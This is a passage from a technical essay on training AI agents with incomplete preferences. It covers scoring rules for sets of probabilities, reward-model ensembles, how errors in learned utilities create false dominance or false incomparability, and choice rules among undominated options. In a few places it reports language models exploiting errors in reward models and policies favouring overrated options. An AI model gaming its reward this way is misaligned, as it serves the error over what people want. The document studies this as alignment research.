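A patient with a single weight w does best by choosing q = w, because the menu is the Brier score in another form. If she has a range of weights, the argument about rain applies unchanged, so the developer cannot assign a treatment to each reported range in a way that always makes reporting her true range the only best choice.

Training a reward model is a different problem, because the network does not receive treatments and value them by its own utilities. The theorem still applies if the developer converts several utilities into a range of probabilities that a person will pick A+ over B and scores that range against her pick, because her pick is an event, like rain. The theorem does not apply to a loss that compares the utilities with a richer answer, such as "cannot say".

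Calling the utility set itself a belief is only an analogy. The forecaster's range concerns an event that will either happen or not, but if the patient has not settled how to weigh sight against hearing, there may be no hidden weight behind her choices.

### Learning uncertainty by minimising a loss

Machine-learning researchers have met a similar difficulty in training networks to estimate the uncertainty in their predictions. Such a network outputs a probability distribution over possible probabilities, for example over a coin's chance of landing heads. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) studies losses computed by drawing probabilities from this distribution, scoring each against the observed outcome and averaging the scores.

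Suppose a network puts half its weight on 0.5 and half on 0.7. Its average Brier loss is 0.17 if the coin lands heads and 0.37 if it lands tails. Putting all its weight on 0.6 would reduce these losses to 0.16 and 0.36. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the reported distribution, which is always the Brier score's penalty for spreading the weight. By Jensen's inequality, spreading the weight never lowers the average loss under any convex loss, so the network does best by putting all its weight on a single value, whether it has seen ten tosses or a million.

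Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and used the Brier score to compute the distribution with the lowest total loss for several weights of this penalty. The table gives the distribution's average entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 9.97 for a uniform distribution.

| Weight of the penalty | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
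|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

With the larger weights, the reported uncertainty falls as tosses accumulate, as it should, but the developer sets its level by choosing the weight. A coin that lands heads 5 percent of the time gave nearly the same figures. The paper proves that the loss fails if the weight is too small or too large, though its two theorems don't rule out a range in between where the loss works.

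In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) sought a result for all losses that compare such a distribution with a plain outcome. Their theorem covers two classes of loss. In the first, the loss varies almost continuously with the report and is lower exactly when the report's average gives the observed outcome a higher probability. In the second, the loss is sometimes lower for a report whose average gives that outcome a lower probability, and the losses for the other outcomes meet a further condition. They acknowledge that the two classes do not cover every case.

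A simpler argument shows that no loss can make the honest report the unique best one for every learner. A learner that splits its belief evenly between 0.5 and 0.7 and a learner certain of 0.6 both expect heads 60 percent of the time. Every report therefore has the same expected loss for both, so their best reports are the same. According to the published theorem, the honest report cannot even tie for best. This seems too strong for the first class of losses, which includes the Brier score of the report's average. An honest report always has the right average, so it ties for best under that score.

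Jensen's inequality applies to reward models because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the rewards. Suppose a network has two reward outputs and training minimises their average loss. If the preference labels for A+ and B are evenly split and the outputs disagree, with reward differences of 1 and −1, their average loss on this pair is 0.81. If both outputs give A+ and B equal reward, it is 0.69. Averaging the two rewards never increases the loss, so this loss does not favour keeping two different utilities. A bonus for disagreement would keep them different, but its size would then affect which pairs the agent treats as incomparable.

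Bengs and colleagues require a loss to make the learner's uncertainty vanish as the data grow, because the coin has one true chance of landing heads. This standard does not carry over to incomplete preferences. A learner that followed it for the patient would eventually rank A+ against B, which is the error that a utility set is meant to avoid. They also trace the difficulty to missing data, since learning a distribution over probabilities requires observing the probabilities themselves, and the data contain only heads and tails. Preference data can be richer, since a person can answer separately for sight and hearing or decline to rank two treatments.

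### Replies to the impossibility results

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give up strict immodesty, so a forecaster may regard other reports as just as rational as her own. They characterise the inaccuracy measures that allow this. According to them, the philosopher James Joyce would instead give up the assumption that a single number can measure inaccuracy, while Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the theorem as a further reason to reject imprecise beliefs. Giving up strict immodesty does not ensure that training produces an honest set. If an honest set and a single probability tie for the lowest loss, the result depends on where training starts or on some other feature of the procedure.

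In Singh and colleagues' scheme, the decision-maker who will use the forecast announces a rule for combining the probabilities in a set and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting utility. If the rule is fixed, a dishonest report can do as well as an honest one. For example, if the decision-maker always acts on the midpoint, a forecaster whose range is 0.5 to 0.7 can report 0.6 and receive the same amount. Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker announce only a distribution over rules beforehand, then draw the rule at random after the report.

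Suppose the decision-maker draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1, acts on λ times the lower end of the range plus 1 − λ times the upper end, and receives the Brier score of that number as a loss. The forecaster combines her own probabilities using the same λ. Reporting her honest range then always leads to the number she considers best, whereas reporting 0.6 does so only when λ is 0.5 and raises her expected loss by about 0.0033 on average. This requires a decision with enough possible actions that different beliefs call for different ones. The paper's formal model has only finitely many actions, which cannot distinguish infinitely many possible sets.

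The scheme also assumes that the forecaster already has an imprecise belief. If a developer trained a network on the same score, and it rained on 60 percent of days, the loss would be lowest when the network reported 0.6 for both ends of the range. So a score that rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting a set of probabilities does not necessarily train a network to have one.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, who include all three authors of the 2012 theorem, keep an ordinary strictly proper score and change what the forecaster reports. She lists every precise forecast that she considers admissible. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe a coin from a factory that makes only coins with a 25 percent or a 75 percent chance of heads. A forecaster whose set contains just these two probabilities could list:

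- 0.25 and 0.75, if she keeps each forecast that is best for some probability in her set;
- every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75, if she keeps each forecast that no other beats under both probabilities;
- only 0.5, if she minimises her worst expected Brier score.

The first rule recovers her set exactly, including the gap in the middle. The second fills the gap, and the third loses the imprecision altogether. The third rule's answer also depends on the score, and Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper score under which it would be about 0.58. So a developer who uses this method has to know which rule the forecaster follows.

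The method also applies to utilities, as in the menu of treatments above. A patient might have one utility that values only sight and another that values only hearing. This patient would keep the two treatments at the ends of the menu under the first rule and the whole menu under the second. Losses that score observed choice sets, such as those of Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier and of Benavoli and colleagues, rely on the same kind of record. They avoid the impossibility results because they compare the learned utilities with all the options a person kept, not with a single outcome. But they still reward only the utilities that the records can distinguish.

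### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train several reward models on the same task, varying the random starting point or the sample of data. When the models are trained on forced choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, they disagree mostly because they have too little data. Treating such an ensemble as a utility set, and two answers as incomparable when the models disagree, would work only if the models disagreed because the person's criteria conflict.

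Suppose each member of the ensemble learns from its own sample of the coin-tossing patient's choices, with the same number of answers for each of the three pairs. The fitted rewards then rank the treatments by how many times she chose each one. About 11 percent of members rank B above A+ with 10 answers per pair, about 2 percent with 30, and below 0.1 percent with 100. With a large enough dataset, nearly all members therefore rank A+ above B, though she does not rank the two. This is false dominance. The members' rankings may also differ on a pair that she does rank if few comparisons cover it, which is false incomparability.

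Experiments with language models have mostly tested ensembles of reward models as a way to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues found that this exploitation fell when they optimised either the lowest reward in the ensemble or the average reward minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods combine the members' rewards into one number, and so produce a complete ranking.

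Later that year Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could score a newly trained language model's answers very differently. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. But the language models still exploited some errors that every member made. Under the unanimity rule, a shared error would look like a firm preference.

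Neither experiment used labels for incomparable answers, so neither shows whether ensembles disagree where people cannot choose. A direct test would include pairs that people repeatedly decline to rank and check whether the ensemble's members still disagree about them as the training data grows.

An ordinary ensemble gives a rough measure of uncertainty about a person's utilities, but not of incompleteness. To represent both, a developer could train an ensemble in which each member has several utility functions and learns from kept options or "cannot say" answers. If the members disagreed about whether a person ranks A+ above B, the assistant would have reason to ask her more questions. If they agreed that she does not rank the two options, more questions would be unlikely to help, and the assistant could leave the choice to her.

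## How errors in the utilities change the preferences

Even a developer with good data and a suitable loss ends up with slightly wrong utilities. In the earlier gradient descent example, an error of about 0.06 in a single number made an agent prefer A+ to C, although the patient does not rank the two. Whether an error changes a comparison depends on how large the error is relative to the comparison's margin.

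### The margin bound

Suppose an agent has the right number of utility functions, since leaving some out can cause false dominance even when the rest are perfect. Suppose also that, for every option p, each learned expected utility Û(p) is within e of the true value U(p). Then for any two options p and q,

Û(p) − Û(q) differs from U(p) − U(q) by at most 2e.

In the worst case, training makes one option's utility e too high and the other's e too low, so a true difference of more than 2e keeps its sign.

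If all the true utilities favour p, the learned utilities preserve the agent's preference for p as long as p's smallest advantage exceeds 2e. They preserve an incomparability between p and q if one true utility favours p by more than 2e and another favours q by more than 2e, whatever the errors in the remaining utilities. The margin of a ranking is therefore the smallest advantage across the utilities, and the margin of an incomparability is the smaller of p's largest advantage and q's largest advantage. If every pair has a margin above 2e, the learned utilities reproduce all the rankings and incomparabilities.

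The table gives the margins for the first patient's treatments. The last two columns show how large e can get before a comparison may change, first for errors in the values of whole treatments and then for errors in the values of outcomes.

| Pair | True relation | Margin | Limit on e (treatments) | Limit on e (outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | A+ preferred | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| A+ and C | incomparable | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
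| A and C | incomparable | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| B and C | incomparable | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A+ and B | incomparable | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.36 |
| A and B | incomparable | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The smallest margin is 0.05, so errors in the values of treatments must stay below 0.025. Suppose they reach 0.03, and training gives these values for sight and hearing:

| Option | True utilities | Learned utilities |
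|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.63, 0.30 |
| A+ | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| C | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.37 |

The learned sight utility places A above A+, while the hearing utility still places A+ above A, so the agent no longer ranks them, which is false incomparability. Both learned utilities place A+ above C, which is false dominance. If the values for B are correct, the agent ranks one pair out of six, just as the patient does, so a developer who only counted the incomparable pairs would not detect either error.

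The limits in the last column are higher because they apply to an agent that learns utilities for outcomes and computes the expected values itself. Similar lotteries give most outcomes similar probabilities, so most of the error cancels when the agent compares them. The error in the difference is at most

e · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, summed over all outcomes x.

This is never more than 2e. For A+ and A it is only 0.2e, because the two treatments differ by 0.05 in the chance of restoring sight, 0.05 in the chance of restoring hearing and 0.10 in the chance of failure. All six comparisons are safe as long as e is below 0.10, which is four times the limit for errors in whole treatments. Besides independence, this is another reason to have the network assign utilities to outcomes and to write the averaging by hand.

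The bound also assumes that the learned and true utilities use the same units. If a learned utility were ten times the true one, the preferences would be right but e would be large. Two utilities can also be close while their preferences differ. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) describes a sequence of utilities that all represent the same preferences but converge to a constant. Each is the original utility divided by a larger number than the last, plus a constant that keeps its overall size fixed. The margins shrink towards zero, so an agent that used the limit would be indifferent between all options.

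### Ties do not survive

The first patient would still not rank A and B with any error below 0.15. The averaging patient is indifferent between them, and an error of 0.001 in the value of either treatment would give her a strict preference.

If an agent has several utilities and two options tie on all of them, errors usually make the options incomparable instead. Suppose each utility's error is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others. The errors in K utilities then all favour the same option with probability 2^(1 − K), which is 50 percent for two utilities and about 6 percent for five. Otherwise, the agent finds the options incomparable. The small-improvement test can show that errors caused the incomparability, because improving one option by more than 2e on every utility makes the agent prefer it.

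Errors break a tie in only one utility just as easily. The weak unanimity rule ranks A′ above A, although the two tie on sight. A learned sight utility with random errors will place A′ below A about half the time, which makes them incomparable. Smaller errors cause the same problem unless they are exactly equal for the two treatments. Under the strict rule, the true utilities make A′ and A incomparable, and the agent wrongly prefers A′ in the other half of the cases. Since a trained network almost never gives two options exactly the same value, both rules produce the same learned preferences and differ only in which of them count as mistakes.

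Schmeidler's theorem in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations* (1971) implies that an agent with incomplete preferences over all lotteries must have some comparisons with zero margins. *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) reports a converse by Khan and Uyanık, that on any set that is not connected, some incomplete preorder with strict preferences is both closed and open. A finite list of options is not connected, so all the patient's comparisons among her four treatments can have positive margins.

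Measures of error differ in whether they distinguish indifference from incomparability. A standard measure, from Kemeny, Snell and Bogart, counts the ordered pairs (x, y) for which x is at least as good as y under one relation but not the other. By this count, an agent that ranks none of the four treatments is at distance 1 from the patient, and an agent indifferent between all of them is at distance 11. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, instead compare the maximal options under each relation in every possible menu. Their measure puts both agents at distance 4, because neither would ever reject an option. Both measures add false dominance and false incomparability together, so a developer who considers one of these errors worse than the other should count them separately.

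### Random errors

The margin bound covers the worst combination of errors, but when errors are random, comparisons with smaller margins are often preserved. Suppose the error in the difference between two options is normally distributed and independent across utilities, and each true difference equals one standard deviation of that error. Each learned difference then has the right sign with probability 0.84. A true ranking is preserved only if all K differences have the right sign, so the probability of preserving it is 0.84^K.

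Suppose all but one of the utilities favour p. The options are then truly incomparable, and errors normally produce false dominance only if they change the sign of the one dissenting utility difference and no others.

| Utilities | True ranking survives | True ranking becomes incomparability | Incomparability with one dissenter becomes a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 42% | 58% | 8% |
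| 10 | 18% | 82% | 3% |

With two utilities, errors reverse the true ranking in the remaining 2.5 percent of cases. As the number of utilities grows, independent errors cause more false incomparability and less false dominance. An assistant with ten utilities of this quality would ask its user to decide most of the comparisons it could have settled itself. A moderate amount of additional data can correct this. To preserve 95 percent of such rankings, the margin must be about 2.0 standard deviations with two utilities and 2.6 with ten. If errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, ten utilities require about 1.7 times as many examples as two.

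Errors in different utilities are often correlated, because the outputs of one network share most of its parameters and are trained on the same examples. If the errors were identical across utilities, a true ranking would be preserved 84 percent of the time and reversed the other 16 percent, for any K. A true incomparability would become a ranking 32 percent of the time, even with ten utilities.

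Errors can also be opposed, raising one utility while lowering the other by the same amount. This may happen when forced choices determine the average of two utilities but give little information about their difference. A true ranking with a margin of one standard deviation on both utilities is then preserved 68 percent of the time and never reversed. If the utilities disagree about two options by equal amounts, false dominance can't occur.

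Errors that are correlated across options, rather than across utilities, help preserve a ranking. Suppose the errors in the values of A and A+ have a standard deviation of 0.035. If all the errors are independent, the ranking of A+ over A survives about 71 percent of the time. If each utility's errors for the two options have a correlation of 0.9, they mostly cancel when the options are compared, and the ranking survives more than 99 percent of the time.

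### Tolerance thresholds

A designer who knows e can add a tolerance t to the unanimity rule, so that p counts as preferred to q only if every learned utility favours p by more than t. Setting t = 2e rules out false preferences, because if a true utility does not favour p, its learned version can favour p by at most 2e. But it may also remove true preferences with margins of up to 4e. In the example with errors of 0.03, a tolerance of 0.06 removes the false preference for A+ over C but doesn't restore the true preference for A+ over A.

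A lenient version counts p as at least as good as q if no learned utility places p more than t below q. In the same example, a threshold of 0.06 restores the preference for A+ over A, because the apparent loss of 0.01 in sight is below the threshold and the gain of 0.08 in hearing is above it. However, the false preference for A+ over C remains, and in general the lenient version ranks options whose utilities conflict only slightly.

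Preferences remain transitive under the cautious version, because if p beats q and q beats r by more than t on every utility, p beats r by more than 2t. Under the lenient version they may not be, because small losses add up. Suppose a patient needs treatment for sight, hearing and smell, with one utility for each, and can choose among three treatments:

| Treatment | Sight | Hearing | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
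| X | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Z | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.06, the agent prefers Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. In each case, the preferred option is 0.10 higher on one utility and only 0.05 lower on each of the others. Such a cycle is impossible with two utilities, because the preferred option always has the higher sum of utilities. But transitivity can still fail. The agent prefers a treatment with values of 0.50 and 0.50 to one with 0.55 and 0.40, and prefers that one to a third with 0.60 and 0.30, but it doesn't rank the first against the third.

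With a fixed threshold, the cautious version violates independence, like the decision-maker with poor discrimination. An agent that learns utilities for outcomes can avoid this by scaling the threshold. It prefers p to q only if every learned utility satisfies

Û(p) − Û(q) > e · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The right-hand side is the largest error that the outcome utilities could cause, so the condition holds exactly when every utility function within e of a learned one favours p. The rule is therefore strict unanimity applied to a larger utility set, and it satisfies transitivity and independence. If the learned utilities are correct and e is 0.10, the agent still prefers A+ to A, because the difference of 0.05 exceeds the threshold of 0.02. A fixed threshold of 2e, or 0.20, would remove this preference.

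### Why a low average loss is not enough

The margin bound depends on the largest error, but training minimises an average. Suppose training gives correct values for 999 of 1,000 treatments and overrates the last one by 0.5 on both utilities. The root-mean-square error is about 0.016, below the limit of 0.025, even though the largest error is 0.5. A random pair includes the overrated treatment only 0.2 percent of the time, so a test with 100 random comparisons would miss it about 82 percent of the time. If the overrated treatment's true values are 0.20 and 0.20, its learned values are 0.70 and 0.70, and it appears to dominate all four of the first patient's treatments. An agent that can choose from the full list will always pick it if no other treatment scores as high as 0.70 on either utility.

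The average error must be extremely small to guarantee that no single error is large. For example, with 1,000 equally weighted options, the root-mean-square error would have to be below about 0.0008 to guarantee that every option's error is below 0.025.

The danger grows when a policy searches many options for high learned utility, because the highest-scoring options tend to be overrated. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the policy searches a million options. With one utility, about one option should be overrated by at least 4.75 standard deviations. With two utilities and independent errors, about one option should be overrated by at least 3.1 standard deviations on both. Requiring unanimity gives some protection, but none if the two utilities have the same errors.

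Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the problem for a single learned reward. A reward model may have low error on its data while a policy trained on it has high regret, meaning that the policy earns far less true reward than the best policy would. They attribute this mainly to distributional shift, because optimisation leads the policy to situations that are rare in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret.

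The largest error is easier to control if utilities can't change abruptly. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers and colleagues assume that a person compares random pairs of options from every part of a d-dimensional space, and that no utility changes faster than a fixed rate. If a learned utility is far off at one point, it must then also be off in a region around that point, and enough random choices will reveal this. With n choices, the largest error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2D)) if the class of possible preferences is not too rich. The theorem gives D = d, but the printed proof supports only D = 2d. In two dimensions, halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data at the theorem's rate and 256 times as much at the rate the proof supports.

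This theorem requires complete preferences because it defines the utility of a bundle of goods as the number u for which the person is indifferent between the bundle and u units of each good. Someone with incomplete preferences may have no such number, like the patient who could not rank partial hearing against a range of gambles on full hearing.

### Whether recovered preferences converge

A developer might hope to recover the preferences themselves, whatever the scale of the utilities. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, an earlier paper by Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), considers a person who picks one option from each of a growing number of pairs. The person's preferences must be complete but need not be transitive. They must also be locally strict, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′ arbitrarily close to x and y such that x′ is strictly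 better than y′. The class of possible preferences must be closed, so that it contains its own limits.

An example shows why the class must be closed. A person prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and an experimenter asks her only about numbers above 0. One possible utility function gives the number 0 a utility of 1, falls to 0 at 1/k, and climbs back to 1. For large enough k, it fits all her answers so far, but it makes 0 one of the best options. Further answers can rule out any particular function of this kind, but a finite number of answers always leaves others that fit.

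Under these assumptions, if the experimenter eventually offers every pair from a dense set of options, all preferences that fit the choices converge to the same limit. The paper also allows for mistakes. The experimenter then selects the preference that contradicts the fewest choices, and this estimate converges to the true preference if the person picks the preferred option more than half the time and the experimenter almost never draws a pair between which the person is indifferent.

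These results can fail in two ways when preferences are incomplete. If the first patient always settles conflicts in favour of sight, the estimates converge to the complete ranking by sight, with false dominance on every incomparable pair. If she tosses a coin, every weighted average of her two utilities fits her other choices equally well and should match about half of her coin tosses. Chance then determines which average contradicts the fewest choices, so the estimate may not converge, however much data the experimenter collects.

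Even the standard definition of convergence is weaker for incomplete preferences. It implies that if the learned relations keep holding x at least as good as y, then x truly is at least as good as y. For any given pair, false dominance and reversed rankings must therefore eventually disappear, but false incomparability may remain. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with options from 0 to 1 and two utilities,

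u(x) = x and vₙ(x) = (x − 1/2 − 1/(2n))².

The first utility ranks option 1 above option 0, and the second ranks option 0 above option 1 by a margin of 1/n, so the two options are incomparable for every n. In the limit, the second utility gives both options the same value, so the weak rule ranks option 1 above option 0. The preferences converge, but the learned relation doesn't rank this pair correctly for any n.

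Completeness prevents a strict preference from becoming incomparability in the limit. *Recovering Utility* includes another convergence theorem, for preferences that never rank a clearly larger payoff below a smaller one. Chambers and colleagues first show that if a person prefers x to y, the limit of the learned preferences does not rank y at least as high as x. They then use completeness to conclude that the limit ranks x above y, since without it the two could be incomparable.

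For lotteries, independence can replace completeness if people can answer "cannot say". Suppose the true dominance cone is closed and has an interior, the answers contain no errors, and the questions eventually cover every pair from a dense set of lotteries. Suppose also that the learner considers only convex cones that fit all the answers. If p − q lies in the interior of the true cone, finitely many other improvements surround it, and once the person has confirmed them, every convex cone that fits must contain p − q. If p − q lies outside the true cone, any learned cone containing it would also contain everything between it and a block of confirmed improvements. Part of that region lies outside the true cone, so the person eventually rejects some difference in it, and the learner must exclude p − q. Every comparison with a positive margin is therefore correct after finitely many answers,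 and only those that depend on a tie may stay wrong.

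## Choosing from a menu when several options are undominated

An agent that follows the unanimity rule can reject any option to which it prefers another one on the menu. Several options often remain, and the agent must still act. If the first patient can choose among treatments A, B and C, she prefers none of them to any other, so all three are maximal. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases:

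- **Maximality.** The agent may choose any maximal option.
- **E-admissibility.** The agent may choose any option that is best in the menu for at least one function in its utility set.
- **Maximin.** The agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, across the functions in the set, is highest.
- **Bewley's status quo rule.** The agent keeps what it has unless it prefers something else to it.

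The table shows what the patient may choose under each rule, first from A, B and C, and then from those three plus an even lottery between A and B. The lottery restores sight with probability 0.45 and hearing with probability 0.45.

| Rule | A, B and C | A, B, C and the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or the lottery |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A, B or the lottery |
| Maximin | C | the lottery |
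| Status quo rule, starting with C | C | the lottery |
| Status quo rule, starting with A | A | A |

### Whether C is a reasonable choice

If the patient gives sight weight w and hearing weight 1 − w, A is worth 0.3 + 0.3w, B is worth 0.6 − 0.3w and C is worth 0.4. C is at least as good as A only if w is at most 1/3, and at least as good as B only if w is at least 2/3. C is maximal because each condition holds for some weights, but it is not E-admissible because no weight meets both.

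This test counts weighted averages of the utilities as members of the utility set. It should, because adding them leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, and two sets that represent the same preferences should not lead to different choices. Suppose treatment D restores sight or hearing with probability 0.50 each. An agent that ignored averages would reject D, because it is not the best treatment for sight or for hearing. But D is best on the average of the two utilities, where it scores 0.50 and A and B score 0.45.

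With more options, a linear program can search for suitable weights. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) suggests finding the maximal options first and then solving one program for each, since every E-admissible option is also maximal. Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, extend the method to an agent that knows only which options someone has rejected from various menus. They compute the most cautious E-admissible choices consistent with those rejections.

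The argument against C is that the even lottery between A and B beats it by 0.05 on each utility. Evren gives a similar example, in which an academic must book a restaurant for a guest who may prefer meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both but less well. The academic prefers none of the three to any other, but tossing a coin between the two specialists may be better than booking the third. Evren credits Klaus Nehring with first noting, in 1997, that incomplete preferences can lead to choices that pairwise comparisons do not explain.

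For preferences that satisfy his axioms, Evren proves that the two rules agree on any menu that contains all the lotteries over its members. On other menus, the E-admissible options are the maximal ones that would still be maximal if the menu included those lotteries. So whether C is acceptable depends on whether the agent can randomise. A policy that outputs action probabilities can randomise, so it has no good reason to choose C. For an agent that cannot randomise, nothing available is better than C.

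Randomising among all the E-admissible options can also do harm. When the menu is A, B and D, all three options are E-admissible, but picking one with equal probability gives each sense only about a 0.47 probability of being restored, which is worse than choosing D. An agent can avoid this by fixing one set of positive weights and randomising only among the options that are best for those weights.

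### What maximin and the status quo rule depend on

Maximin selects C because its worst-case value is 0.40, while those of A and B are both 0.30. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives a parallel example about beliefs. Someone knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and can take one of six bets. The maximin choice is a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, but at every probability in the range some other bet has a higher expected payoff. Choosing at random between two of the other bets can also beat it. One pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and the other pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Taking the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

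The bets' payoffs are all in the same units, but the patient's preferences do not fix the relative scale of her two utilities. Doubling the hearing utility would change the worst-case values of A, B and C to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.40, so maximin would select A. Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this problem because rescaling a utility does not change which of two options is higher on that utility, or which options are best under some weighted average of the utilities.

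Maximin also hides incompleteness from an observer. A maximin agent values A and B at 0.30 each and A+ at 0.35, so it always chooses A+ over B. In the small-improvement test, it therefore looks like an agent that is indifferent between A and B.

Troffaes also notes that as an agent's beliefs become more precise, the sets of maximal and E-admissible options can only shrink, whereas maximin may select an option it previously did not. He considers maximin appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

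Under the status quo rule, the patient's choice depends on which treatment she already has. This suits an assistant with a safe default, such as leaving a user's files as they are, because the assistant then acts only when acting is better according to every utility function. But a designer has to decide what counts as the status quo, and doing nothing is not always safe. The patient may also need a second rule. If she has C, and someone offers one treatment with values of 0.45 and 0.45 and another with 0.42 and 0.55, she prefers both to C but has no preference between them, so the status quo rule doesn't determine which one she should choose.

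### Consistency across menus

To compare rules, economists ask how an agent's choices from different menus fit together. They describe the choices by a choice function, which assigns to each menu the options that the agent would be willing to take. Benavoli and colleagues set up their AI safety problem in this way. In their example, an employee of an online shop can refund a customer, refuse, or ask for the product back to inspect it. Benavoli and Azzimonti list three conditions:

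- **Chernoff:** if the agent would take an option from a menu, it would also take it from any smaller menu that contains it.
- **Expansion:** if the agent would take an option from each of two menus, it would also take it from the two menus combined.
- **Aizerman:** if someone removes options that the agent would not take, no other option becomes acceptable as a result.

Hervé Moulin published two relevant results in 1985, both for finitely many options. A choice function meets the Chernoff, Aizerman and Expansion conditions exactly when there is a list of rankings under which the chosen options are always the undominated ones. It meets Chernoff and Aizerman exactly when there is a list of rankings under which the chosen options are always those that are best in at least one ranking. Maximality therefore satisfies all three conditions, while E-admissibility may violate Expansion. In the patient's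 case, E-admissibility lets her choose C from A and C, because C is better for hearing, and from B and C, because C is better for sight, but not from all three.

*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) uses a related property to separate the two rules. Under maximality, an agent would take an option from a menu exactly when it would take that option when paired with each of the others, so its choices between pairs determine all its other choices. This is not true under E-admissibility, and an experimenter who offers only pairs cannot tell which rule an agent follows.

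A choice rule is path independent if an agent can divide a menu into parts, choose from each part, and then choose among the survivors without changing the result. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) includes a proof that maximality is path independent for any transitive strict preference. In a finite menu, any option that is not maximal is worse than some maximal option. That maximal option survives the first round, so it eliminates the worse option in the second round if that option is still there.

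E-admissibility is also path independent. If an option is best in the whole menu for some utility, it is also best for that utility in its own part and among the survivors. Conversely, if an option is best among the survivors for some utility, then for that utility it is at least as good as the best option in each part, so it is best overall. A system can therefore search a large catalogue in batches under either rule.

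Maximin meets all these conditions because it ranks options by a single number, but it violates independence. A maximin patient is indifferent between A and B, so by independence she should value an even lottery between them the same as either treatment. Instead, she values the lottery at 0.45 and each treatment at 0.30.

The status quo rule is not path independent, so the final choice can depend on the order in which options are offered. Suppose the patient starts with C and is offered two treatments one at a time, one with values of 0.45 and 0.45 and the other with values of 0.42 and 0.55. The patient takes whichever comes first and then keeps it. Whether such sequences can leave an agent worse off is a separate question about repeated choice.

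Minimax regret, another common rule, fails even the Chernoff condition. An option's regret is the most that an agent could lose, under any of its utilities, by not taking the best option for that utility. With only A and C on the menu, A has a regret of 0.10 for hearing and C has a regret of 0.20 for sight, so the rule selects A. Adding B raises A's regret to 0.30, because B is much better for hearing, and leaves C's at 0.20. The rule now selects C, which it rejected when B was not on the menu.

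### How errors affect the chosen options

Suppose the menu is finite and fixed, and the learned utilities converge to the true ones. If every true utility ranks q above p, the margin bound implies that every learned utility eventually does too. So if p remains undominated under the strict rule as the errors shrink, no option beats p on every true utility. An agent that picks a maximal option according to its learned utilities will therefore eventually pick only options that are truly maximal.

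The agent may never identify all the maximal options. Under the strict rule, A and A′ are both maximal, since they tie on sight and A′ is better only for hearing. If the learned sight utility is always slightly higher for A′, the agent will always reject A. This does little harm if the agent only has to choose, because A′ is also maximal, but it matters for an assistant that should show its user every undominated option. With the cautious tolerance of 2e, the assistant's list includes every truly maximal option, along with some that are not maximal.

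Under the weak rule, an agent can keep choosing the wrong option even as its learned utilities converge to the true ones. Suppose A and A′ both have a true sight value of 0.60, and A′ is better for hearing by 0.05, so A′ dominates A. After n rounds of training, the learned sight utility gives A′ a value of 0.60 − 1/n, and every other learned value is correct. A then appears better for sight by 1/n, so it is maximal at every round. An agent that chooses A gives up 0.05 in hearing for an advantage in sight that exists only because of the error.

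The same failure occurs with perfect utilities if the menu changes slightly. In an example from Gorno and Rivello, a consumer with one unit of money has utilities q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂ for quantities q₁ and q₂ of two goods. The first good costs 1 and the second costs 1 + 1/n. Spending everything on the first good is undominated for every n, because it gives the highest value of the first utility. When both prices are 1, spending everything on the second good dominates it, giving the same value of the first utility and twice the value of the second.

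Claude Berge's maximum theorem covers complete preferences. If utility is continuous and the menu changes continuously, the limit of best options is a best option. According to Gorno and Rivello, Mark Walker extended the theorem in 1979 to incomplete preferences whose strict part is open, meaning that small enough changes to the options never undo a strict preference. Evren shows that openness alone is enough, and diagrams a case where the weak rule fails.

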